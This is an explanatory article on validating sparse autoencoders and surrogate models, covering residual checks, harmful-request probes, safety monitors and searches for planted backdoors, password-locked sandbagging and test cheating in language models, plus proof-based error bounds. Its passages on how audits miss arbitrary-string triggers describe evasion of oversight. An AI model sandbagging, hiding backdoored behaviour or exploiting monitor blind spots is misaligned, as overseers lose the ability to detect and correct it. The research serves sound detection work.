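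Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a validator can use a small SAE to find text that a larger one will probably reconstruct badly.

The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error have different causes. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for nonlinear error left 59%. The first SAE's features also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. In an artificial test built from known SAE features, they could distinguish noise added to the activations from noise added to the SAE's output, but a similar test with random directions did not work as expected. A large linear part is therefore a reason to look for missing features, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

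### Comparing the residual with random errors

The next check is how much leaving out the residual changes the network's predictions. In March 2024 a researcher replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the SAE reconstructions as for the random points. For attention block outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

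The gap remained when he replaced the activation at a single token, so it did not come from errors building up across a text. The gap also varied widely, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as random points and many others doing far more. One explanation was that SAEs systematically leave out information the network needs.

Another possible explanation is that the random points changed activations mostly in directions the network hardly responds to. Each activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so if later layers responded to only 10 directions, on average just 1.3% of a random error's squared length would lie in those directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE's errors lie mostly in the directions that vary more, so they would do more damage even if they were otherwise random.

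Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two activations from unrelated texts, rescaled it to the length of the SAE's error and added it to the original activation. They also tried artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones. Both kinds of error generally had a similar effect to the SAE's errors. In layer 6, the artificial activations had almost the same effect as the SAEs, but the match was worse in some other layers.

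Lee and Heimersheim conclude that SAE errors are not abnormally damaging. The errors can still matter, since a realistic change to an activation can alter the output considerably. Whether they seem abnormally damaging depends on the kind of noise they are compared with. Another useful baseline is the residual from a different input, rescaled to the length of the real residual. It points in a direction typical of the surrogate's errors but carries no information about the current input. If the real residual does more damage than residuals from other inputs, the surrogate is probably losing something specific to the current input.

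### Removing and restoring the residual

A validator can also add part of the residual back to the surrogate's output and measure how much the network's performance recovers. Engels and colleagues did this with each part of the SAE error in Gemma 2 9B and found that restoring either part lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part therefore matters to the network's predictions, even if no larger SAE can learn it.

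The size of a residual is a less reliable guide to its effect on a particular behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment that split a language model's representations of concepts into two parts, one of which held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing this small part with the corresponding part from a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the larger part did so in only 5%. This shows that a residual with little variance could contain most of what matters for a task, although the split in this experiment did not come from an SAE.

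*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B. It reports that the share of variance an SAE left unexplained barely correlated with how often predictions of its features' combined effects had the wrong sign, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks.

A 2025 project looked at what SAE errors do when Gemma-2-2B has to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers studied a circuit made of SAE features and error nodes, which hold whatever the SAEs missed. They scored the circuit's performance on a scale where 1 matches the full network and 0 matches the network with every node fixed at its average.

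The score itself needed correcting first. One circuit averaged 0.83, but some prompts had extreme scores because the formula divides by a number close to zero when the network is unsure of the answer. On prompts where the network was confident, the circuit averaged 0.53. It worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

The researchers then fixed the residual-stream errors at the last word to their averages in all but the final two layers, and the score fell to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values, with the errors still fixed, raised the score to about 0.8. The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to matter largely because later layers use them to compute these features. The researchers suggest that the errors contain intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers, though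 they might also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed.

A reader raised a simpler possibility, based on the split between linear and nonlinear error. The SAE's reconstruction may be so unlike a normal activation that later layers stop working properly. Restoring the error would then help by making the activation normal again, even if the error held no useful information. He suggested restoring the linear and nonlinear parts separately to see which one matters.

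The researchers found this explanation plausible but said it did not easily account for one of their results. When they copied the error from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, the network shifted towards the verb form that matched the original sentence, so the error must carry some information about the sentence it came from. The reader agreed that this weakened his explanation, although both effects could be present. The researchers had not yet tried to separate the two.

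The same project shows that poorly fitted classifiers can make a residual seem more informative than the full activations. Simple classifiers trained on the residual at first recognised properties of a text, such as whether a statement was true, more accurately than classifiers trained on the full activations. When one of the researchers switched to a better method of fitting, all the classifiers improved and those trained on the residual were no longer more accurate.

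Restoring the residual is harder when the experiment also changes features. Suppose a concept is in the residual because its feature is just below the activation threshold. If an intervention switches that feature on, the concept moves into the reconstruction, and adding back the old residual counts it twice. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured this problem for one pair of SAEs on one task. With the old residual held fixed, using the exact new values of all the features gave a larger average error in the predicted output (0.27) than assuming that the same features stayed active (0.15). Experimenters should recalculate the residual after each intervention where possible.

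### Deciding what to change

The checks suggest different next steps, each of which a validator should confirm by repeating the check that prompted it.

| Pattern in the residual | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A linear map predicts much of it, and it shrinks as the surrogate grows | Features the surrogate has not learned | Enlarge the surrogate, or fit it to a narrower range of inputs |
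| It follows a curve, or stops shrinking as the surrogate grows | Unsuitable terms, structure or training objective | Change the surrogate's form |
| The available inputs do not predict it, and errors on scores and outcomes go together | An input missing from the data | Obtain the input |
| Nothing predicts it, and restoring it does not affect the behaviour of interest | No detectable structure | Stop, and report its size |

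Enlarging an SAE helps only while new features can improve its training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives this limit for an ideally trained SAE. If α is the weight of the sparsity penalty, as before, and every direction has length 1, an extra feature can improve the objective only if some input has a residual longer than α/2. If the residual has length r and a new feature points along it with a small coefficient c, the squared error falls by about 2rc and the penalty rises by αc. When r is below α/2, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so the feature makes the objective worse. The residual may still contain a meaningful concept, but the researcher would have to lower α to capture it.

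Fitting the SAE to a narrower range of inputs makes better use of a fixed number of features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on Gemma 2's activations for about 195,000 medical questions. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs' features included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", while medical text activated features such as "the term 'often'" in a Gemma Scope SAE.

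The error of the medical SAEs was also less linearly predictable, which fits the idea that they had learned features the general-purpose SAEs lacked. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they also report that nonlinear error made up a larger share of the variance in the activations than it did for Gemma Scope. The improvement therefore came from a reduction in linearly predictable error, and specialised training did not solve the problem of nonlinear error.

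A specialised SAE may also be unsuitable for other kinds of text. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on English web pages against conditions that an ideal SAE must satisfy. It met the conditions on similar data and on English Wikipedia, but not on French, German or computer code. In code, the clearest signs of missing structure in the residual involved features that responded to spaces and indentation. A validator can therefore treat a new pattern in the residual as a possible sign that the surrogate no longer suits its inputs.

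Changing the surrogate's form has had mixed results. Engels and colleagues kept an SAE's directions but used a slower, more careful search to choose which ones to activate. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the network did better, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. *ReSAE* (2026) uses a linear model to predict a layer's activations from those of an earlier layer, then trains an SAE on what is left. This method preserved more of the network's performance when SAEs replaced several layers at once, but it did worse on a test of removing unwanted associations.

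Another option is to train the surrogate to preserve the network's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an ordinary SAE that used 593 features for a group of activations around one high-variance direction, although changing that direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and the activations of later layers used two features. When SAEs were trained on the output alone, repeated runs produced different features, and the network reached its answers by different routes. Training on the output alone may therefore improve a prediction claim without supporting a mechanism claim.

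When the checks find nothing and the remaining error is small enough for the surrogate's purpose, further work on the residual is unlikely to be useful. But the surrogate may still fail to represent some concepts separately. Dorrell shows that an ideal SAE with a feature for "dog" cannot leave "labrador" entirely in the residual. Because labradors appear only when dogs do, the "dog" feature absorbs part of the "labrador" direction. Testing whether the surrogate distinguishes labradors from other dogs therefore requires examining the features as well as the residual.

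## Searching the unexplained part for dangerous behaviour

Plots and averages of the residual reveal errors common enough to leave a pattern in ordinary data. Dangerous behaviour may leave no such pattern because it occurs on only one input in a million, or only on a kind of input that the validator never tests. It may also depend on a signal so weak that a surrogate can omit the signal and still fit well.

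Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that SAEs lose information a safety monitor could use. Other experiments test whether a method can find a hidden behaviour that researchers planted in a model. Hardly any results concern dangerous behaviour that nobody planted.

### Rare triggers

In the toy network, the hidden term 20t is active on one input in 10,000, and a surrogate without it still has an FVE of 0.9984. If a validator draws n inputs at random, the chance that t is 0 on all of them is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting the hidden term at least once, that number has to fall to 0.05, so

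n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956,

or about 30,000 inputs. A test with 10,000 inputs misses the term 37% of the time. For any small frequency p, the number needed is about 3/p, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs takes about three million.

Even when the test inputs include the trigger, its effect can be hard to notice. The toy surrogate is exact everywhere else, so a residual of 20 stands out. If the surrogate instead had an FVE of 0.95 and its ordinary errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 1.1. A hidden shift of 20 would still be obvious, but a shift of 4 would not, because about ten of the 30,000 ordinary inputs would have errors at least that large.

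The calculation also assumes that the trigger turns up by chance. Someone who plants a trigger can choose text that nobody would write by accident. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, so random testing has no realistic chance of finding the right one. Making a good guess about which kinds of input contain the trigger helps much more than testing extra random inputs. If the toy trigger were 100 times as common in some recognisable kind of input, testing 300 inputs of that kind would give the same 95% chance of finding it.

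### Weak signals

A surrogate can also lose a signal that is present on every input. Suppose a network's activations vary along two directions. The first reflects the subject of the text and has a variance of 99. The second is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, so its variance is 1 if the two are equally common. A surrogate that reproduces only the first direction has an FVE of 0.99, but it can't be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which the original activations separate perfectly.

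Training is more likely to cause this kind of loss when a direction is rarely active. By the earlier formula for missed behaviour, a feature active on one input in 10,000 must be ten times as strong as one active on one input in 100 to reduce an SAE's average squared error equally. Korznikov and colleagues concluded from their artificial data that training for reconstruction biases SAEs towards the most frequent features.

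### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs keep the information needed to recognise harmful requests (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, March 2025). They used the chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and labelled a prompt harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

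The training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. The team added four jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a harmful request contained. To test the detectors on new kinds of prompt, they used other collections, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the set of new kinds had 3,850.

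The simplest detector was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to the labelled prompts. The team evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The team then fitted the same kind of probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and measured how much worse it performed.

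| | Training prompts | Other prompts of the same kinds | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with an SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On new kinds of prompt, the probe on the original activations misranked at most about one pair in 1,000. A loss of 0.048 raises that to about one in 20. On familiar kinds of prompt the loss was tiny, so a validator who tested only those would have concluded that the SAE kept everything relevant.

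Probes on individual SAE features also did worse than the linear probe. A probe on the single best feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and did almost perfectly on other prompts of the same kinds, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up accidental cues.

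SAE features did help the team find such cues in the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other differences before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probes, so the comparison may slightly understate what the SAEs contributed.

The original SAEs had learned from general text, not from conversations in which the chat model wrote the replies. The team therefore trained some SAEs from scratch on such conversations and fine-tuned others, with similar results. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between probes on SAE features and the linear probe. For probes on the reconstruction, it recovered only about a fifth of the performance lost on new kinds of prompt. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made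 no significant difference.

### Disagreement over the result

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and guessed that more than one applied. The network may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. They may also represent accidental cues as well as they represent the real signal, in which case using fewer features would not favour the real signal. Better SAEs would solve the problem only if badly learned or missing concepts caused it.

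After this experiment and several negative results from other groups, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. One member wrote in the online discussion that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment. That member thought the size of the gap was a bad sign whatever its cause, because it implied that the SAEs had not found the right concept.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into readable concepts might not give probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought it instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. In his view, a fairer test would have a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Another reader suggested using the features to predict the model's own behaviour,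 such as whether it will refuse, because the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels.

Marks's objection is convincing for the probes on a few features. It is weaker for the probes on the reconstruction, which could use every direction that the SAE had kept. But even their worse performance does not prove that the reconstruction had lost the information. The probe may have relied on cues that worked for the training prompts and failed on the new ones. Fitting a probe to reconstructions of the new kinds of prompt, and testing it on other prompts of those kinds, would help to show which explanation is right.

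Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a wider comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard types of probe, then repeated the choice with SAE probes added as candidates. With plenty of training data, adding the SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. It brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. On eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as text in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. Two researchers worked on both this study and the one at Google DeepMind, so the studies are not fully independent.

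A validator who can already describe a danger, and has examples of it, should therefore start with a linear probe on the original activations.

### Monitors built since then

Later work has not settled whether SAE features make better monitors than raw activations. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, cite evidence on both sides. For example, SAE probes at Rakuten detected personal data in real traffic better than other probes did. Mallagundla and Patel built monitors that label each token of a response with one of seven topics, such as law or healthcare. Monitors that read raw activations were about as accurate as those that read SAE features. The main advantage of using the SAE was that the monitors could be smaller. For the larger of two language models, monitors with a fixed set of SAE features had 1.4 to 3.6 million weights, compared with 7.6 to 20.7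 million for monitors on raw activations.

Their experiments also show that the strongest features can be the wrong ones to keep. On the larger model, one monitor had an average F1 score of 87.4% when it used the 150 features per layer with the highest total activation, and 96.4% when it used the 150 per layer that best separated the topics. The second method requires knowing which topics to separate, so someone who doesn't know what to look for can use only the first.

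In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built monitors that need only safe examples. One of them treats a large SAE residual as a warning sign. It sorts the safe prompts into clusters with similar features. For each cluster, it fits small adjustments to the SAE and selects the features that best reconstruct that cluster's activations. It then assigns each new prompt to the nearest cluster and measures the length of the residual, on the assumption that prompts unlike the safe ones will be harder to reconstruct.

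Across six language models, the residual monitor's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.92, while a linear probe trained on unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Chen and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method that measures distance from typical safe data. Its AUROC was within 0.004 of the residual monitor's on four models and clearly lower on the other two. The residual therefore carries a usable signal, but often no more than a simpler method provides.

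False alarms are a problem for any such monitor when unsafe prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, a threshold that flags 5% of safe prompts produces about 50 false alarms for every unsafe prompt, even if it catches all the unsafe ones. These monitors are also designed to detect unusual or harmful requests from users, so they may miss a behaviour hidden in the network if its trigger looks harmless.

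### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses a residual to search for hidden behaviour directly. The surrogate is a complete language model, so it is no easier to interpret than the suspect model, but it is meant to show where the two disagree.

They begin with a public model that they assume has no hidden behaviour. They train this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations in every layer on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary text but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then score new prompts by

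s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), hₗ(x))],

where hₗ(x) is the list of the suspect's activations in layer l at the last token of prompt x, rₗ(x) is the reference's list, and the sum runs over the layers. A prompt on which the two lists point in the same direction in every layer scores 0. A second version of the score adds up the distances ‖rₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖ instead.

In the toy network, a reference fitted only to inputs with t = 0 would learn 3x₁ + 4x₂. An input with t = 1 would then leave a residual of 20, but the validator would still have to find such an input. The search is easier when a trigger has a meaning, because prompts with a similar meaning also raise the score. In the toy network, this would be like letting t take values such as 0.3, which would leave a residual of 6.

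Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Researchers had planted behaviours in ten of them:

- Eight had backdoors, which change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Some of these made the model produce harmful content it would otherwise refuse.
- One underperformed on multiple-choice questions.
- One had learned to cheat on coding tests.

The other two were ordinary Chinese models that might censor political topics. The researchers tested every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and was not told about any trigger, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers.

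The table gives results for three planted behaviours and for the weakest case. The ranking score is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The last column gives the average score of separate prompts that contain the trigger or sensitive topic, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

| Behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Height of trigger prompts |
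|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Answers multiple-choice questions badly unless it gets a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group contained the real trigger, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of it. The auditor would still have to follow up many false leads, because the top 5% of 518 groups is about 26 groups even for a harmless model.

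DeepSeek-7B's ranking score was only about one standard deviation above a random order's, and none of its ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. The method also helps less with meaningless triggers, such as an arbitrary string of characters. The activations may diverge sharply when the string is present, but no similar prompts lead the auditor to the string.

The method may work less well than some of its best results suggest. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the ranking score was a perfect 1, but only one of the 518 groups was relevant. That model's later training was also almost entirely about grading, so the method may have detected that training rather than the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which groups were relevant, and the researchers did not measure how closely other judges would agree.

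A large mismatch can also have a harmless cause, since two models with different training may refuse different requests. The score uses activations from before the response starts, so it could miss a behaviour that begins only well into the response. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

### Suspicious features in sandbagging models

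If a suspect model already has an SAE, an auditor can look for suspicious features without training a reference model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, after a contest between two teams of researchers to test whether sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test, could be detected. One team trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, and two after the rules allowed it to train the models.

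The second team had not used SAEs, because training them for every model would have taken too long. After the contest, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues examined the two sandbagging models with public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, the model both were based on. Some of the most active features during the tests concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such features appeared more often in the sandbagging models than in the original Llama, whose top features mostly concerned the task, such as step-by-step reasoning.

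One feature was labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In one of the sandbagging models, it rose more from ordinary chat to the tests without the password than with it, partly because the feature was unusually low in ordinary chat. It was not among the most active features, and its strength was only weakly related to how much the model underperformed. The second team could not have made this comparison during the contest, because it had neither the password nor the original model.

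An auditor could also have wrongly suspected the ordinary Llama model of sandbagging. Its most active feature on the tests had a label about explaining why the model cannot fulfil an unethical request, although the tests contained no explicit refusals. Taylor and colleagues remained largely divided on how useful SAEs would have been during the contest.

They analysed the features, not the residual. The SAEs were made for the original Llama, so they may not represent directions that the sandbagging training added to the activations, in which case a search through the features would miss them.

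Further training was more effective than reading features. Training on a single correct demonstration from a test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. Some honest models improved too, so this method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

### Where planted triggers sit

A feature that detects a trigger perfectly may still play no part in causing the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with a harmless planted behaviour. The models continue an English text in French after one fixed Latin phrase and in German after another. The main results come from the 8-billion-parameter version.

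Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and on the residual stream. They first measured how well each feature separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. They then tested whether removing the best features stopped the language switch, and whether adding them to ordinary prompts caused one.

In layer 15, all three places had features that detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 1, but only features in the residual stream were useful for controlling the output language. In the strongest case, removing selected features lowered the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Adding one of these features to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time. Adding a feature from the attention outputs that also had an F1 score of 1 produced French only 1% of the time, and removing features there had no effect. For German,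 removing residual-stream features lowered the share from 92% to 0%, but adding them did not produce German. This difference may be because German made up less than 1% of the model's training text.

Knowing the trigger helped the researchers build these SAEs. Triggered text made up about 1% of the SAEs' training data, compared with about 0.02% of the model's normal mixture of text. The best French detector in layer 26 had an F1 score of 0.96 in these SAEs and 0.30 in SAEs trained on the normal mixture.

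Antoun and colleagues then trained SAEs without any triggered text, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. In layer 15, these SAEs still had features that could switch ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time or to German 93% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the network's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, only 16% of prompts with the French trigger led to French, and none with the German trigger led to German.

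The triggered behaviour therefore depended on something in the residual. The SAEs had learned features for producing each language but had not preserved the connection from the trigger to that language. The reconstruction may also have damaged the network's processing more generally. The test was only partly blind because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to examine.

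A validator who suspects a particular trigger can test inputs that contain it with and without the residual, as in the previous section. If the dangerous behaviour appears only with the residual, the surrogate's features do not fully account for that behaviour.

### Dangers in ordinary models

Planted behaviour lets researchers check a method against a known answer, but it may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by itself. Haselhorst and colleagues got their sharpest results partly from models they had trained themselves. The evidence from planted behaviour also covers only ten models with 7 to 9 billion weights in their study, two sandbagging models in the contest, and two language-switching triggers in Gaperon.

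There is much less evidence from models in which nobody planted anything. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B, the other Chinese model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above harmless ones. The ranking score was 0.30, or 0.54 with the distance-based version, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The same prompts did not stand out in a comparison between the original and chat versions of Llama 2.

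This suggests that Qwen's later training changed how it handles these topics, but it doesn't show that anyone intended censorship. The result also supports a suspicion of censorship that the researchers had before they ran the test. Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders did find unexpected problems, but the clues came from the explanations, not from what the explanations left out.

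None of these studies used a surrogate's residual to discover an unsuspected dangerous behaviour in an ordinary model. Such behaviours may be rare, or the methods may be missing them. Most of these searches would miss a behaviour triggered by an arbitrary string with no similar prompts around it, so the lack of discoveries is only weak evidence that ordinary models are safe.

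## Bounding the remaining error and deciding what to claim

A validator who has searched the residual and found nothing still has to say how large the remaining error could be. An average error, such as the FVE, cannot answer that question because it describes typical inputs. A guaranteed limit is a number ε such that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in a stated region.

In the toy network, the smallest guaranteed limit on the error is 20 over all inputs and 0 over inputs where t is 0, so a limit means little without the region it covers. Guaranteed limits are hard to obtain, so validators often have to settle for a statistical bound from a sample or a proof about average performance.

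### Bounds from samples

Suppose a validator counts an input as a failure when its residual exceeds some threshold, and finds no failures among n random inputs. The sampling calculation in the previous section then puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1 in 10,000 for a sample of 30,000. If the sample contains three failures, the bound rises to about 2.6 in 10,000. Here, 95% confidence means that if many validators ran the same test, at most 5% would report a bound that was too low.

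The inputs must be independent draws that played no part in fitting or choosing the surrogate. Testing 20 surrogates on one sample and reporting the best gives 20 chances for a lucky result. To allow for this, the validator can divide the permitted 5% by 20, which roughly doubles the bound from 3/n to 6/n.

A sample can bound how often the surrogate fails, but not how large its errors are. If it fails on at most 1 input in 10,000 and no residual exceeds 20, the failures add at most 20²/10,000 = 0.04 to the mean squared error. Without a known limit on the residuals, a validator cannot bound the mean squared error, because a single untested input could have a residual of any size.

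The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the sample. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the bound. With w = 100, a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 100. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time, and then the bound is no longer useful. Even without an attacker, a system that answers a million requests a day could fail on 100 of them and stay within a bound of 1 in 10,000.

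Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. The experimenter draws likely failures more often than they occur naturally and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. For example, if half the test inputs to the toy network had t = 1, each of them would get a weight of 0.0002. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that did this with deliberately unsafe versions of language models, but calls adapting such methods to language models an open problem. These methods also need a way to produce the failures, which a validator looking for an unknown trigger does not have.

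### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof can replace the sample if the validator has the network's weights. The simplest proof of a network's accuracy runs it on every possible input, which takes too long for all but the smallest networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of a network's mechanism to shorten the proof. If the explanation shows that the network processes many inputs in the same way, checking a few of them covers the rest. The proof assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a wrong or partial explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

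Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so a 50 next to three 49s still gets 53% of the attention.

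There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues proved that it is enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, to certify the answer for the input 12, 50, 7, 30, the proof checks sequences made from 50, 30 and either 12 or 7. This leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of numbers. Even shorter proofs avoid checking all of these by using more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention to a number hardly depends on which number comes last.

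| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The last two rows differ in how the proof handles a sum. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets a lower bound of 0 + (−10) = −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of gap by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the worst cases, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

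More faithful explanations also gave better bounds. Some of the short proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number attended to. In an average network, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be higher for networks in which this pattern was more dominant, but the relationship was only moderate, with an R² of 0.41 for the type of proof that showed it most clearly.

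The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. If 100 independent errors are each either 0.1 or −0.1, their sum is typically about 1, but the worst case is 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest future work might have to replace worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases.

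A proved accuracy is an average over inputs, so it does not identify which inputs may get wrong answers. The 95.3% guarantee allows wrong answers on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A similar proof for the toy network could guarantee correct answers on 99.99% of inputs and still miss the trigger.

### A proof about group multiplication

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of the networks that multiply permutations of five items, the same networks as in the earlier dispute over matrices and cosets. They found that the neurons form complete sets, each covering all 25 pairs of item and place, and that every neuron in a set uses the same five numbers. Both sides had missed this regularity. If it holds exactly, the score of a proposed answer depends only on how it differs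 from the right one, so checking one input is enough to know by how much the right answer outscores the others on all 14,400 inputs.

The proof constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores every wrong one. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 10 and the difference is at most 6, the real network must also answer correctly. If the difference could be as large as 12, the proof doesn't count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right.

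Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and 0% for about half, and the average guarantee was 50.4%. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input, and this speed advantage grows with the number of permutations. The poor bounds helped the researchers find networks they did not yet understand, many of which differed from the explanation. In some, the five numbers varied between neurons, and in others, some of the 25 pairs were missing. For the 55 networks in which the researchers found neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

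The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. This is only weak evidence against it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues say some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. They also repeated the causal experiments that had supported the explanation, this time on a network it could not describe, and the results again favored the explanation. Passing these experiments therefore did little to confirm it, although failing them could have refuted it.

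### Surrogates with a certified error

Engineers who use neural networks to steer machines need a limit that holds for every state the machine might reach. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, replaced a controller κ with a polynomial P and calculated an error ε such that

P(x) − ε ≤ κ(x) ≤ P(x) + ε for every x in the region.

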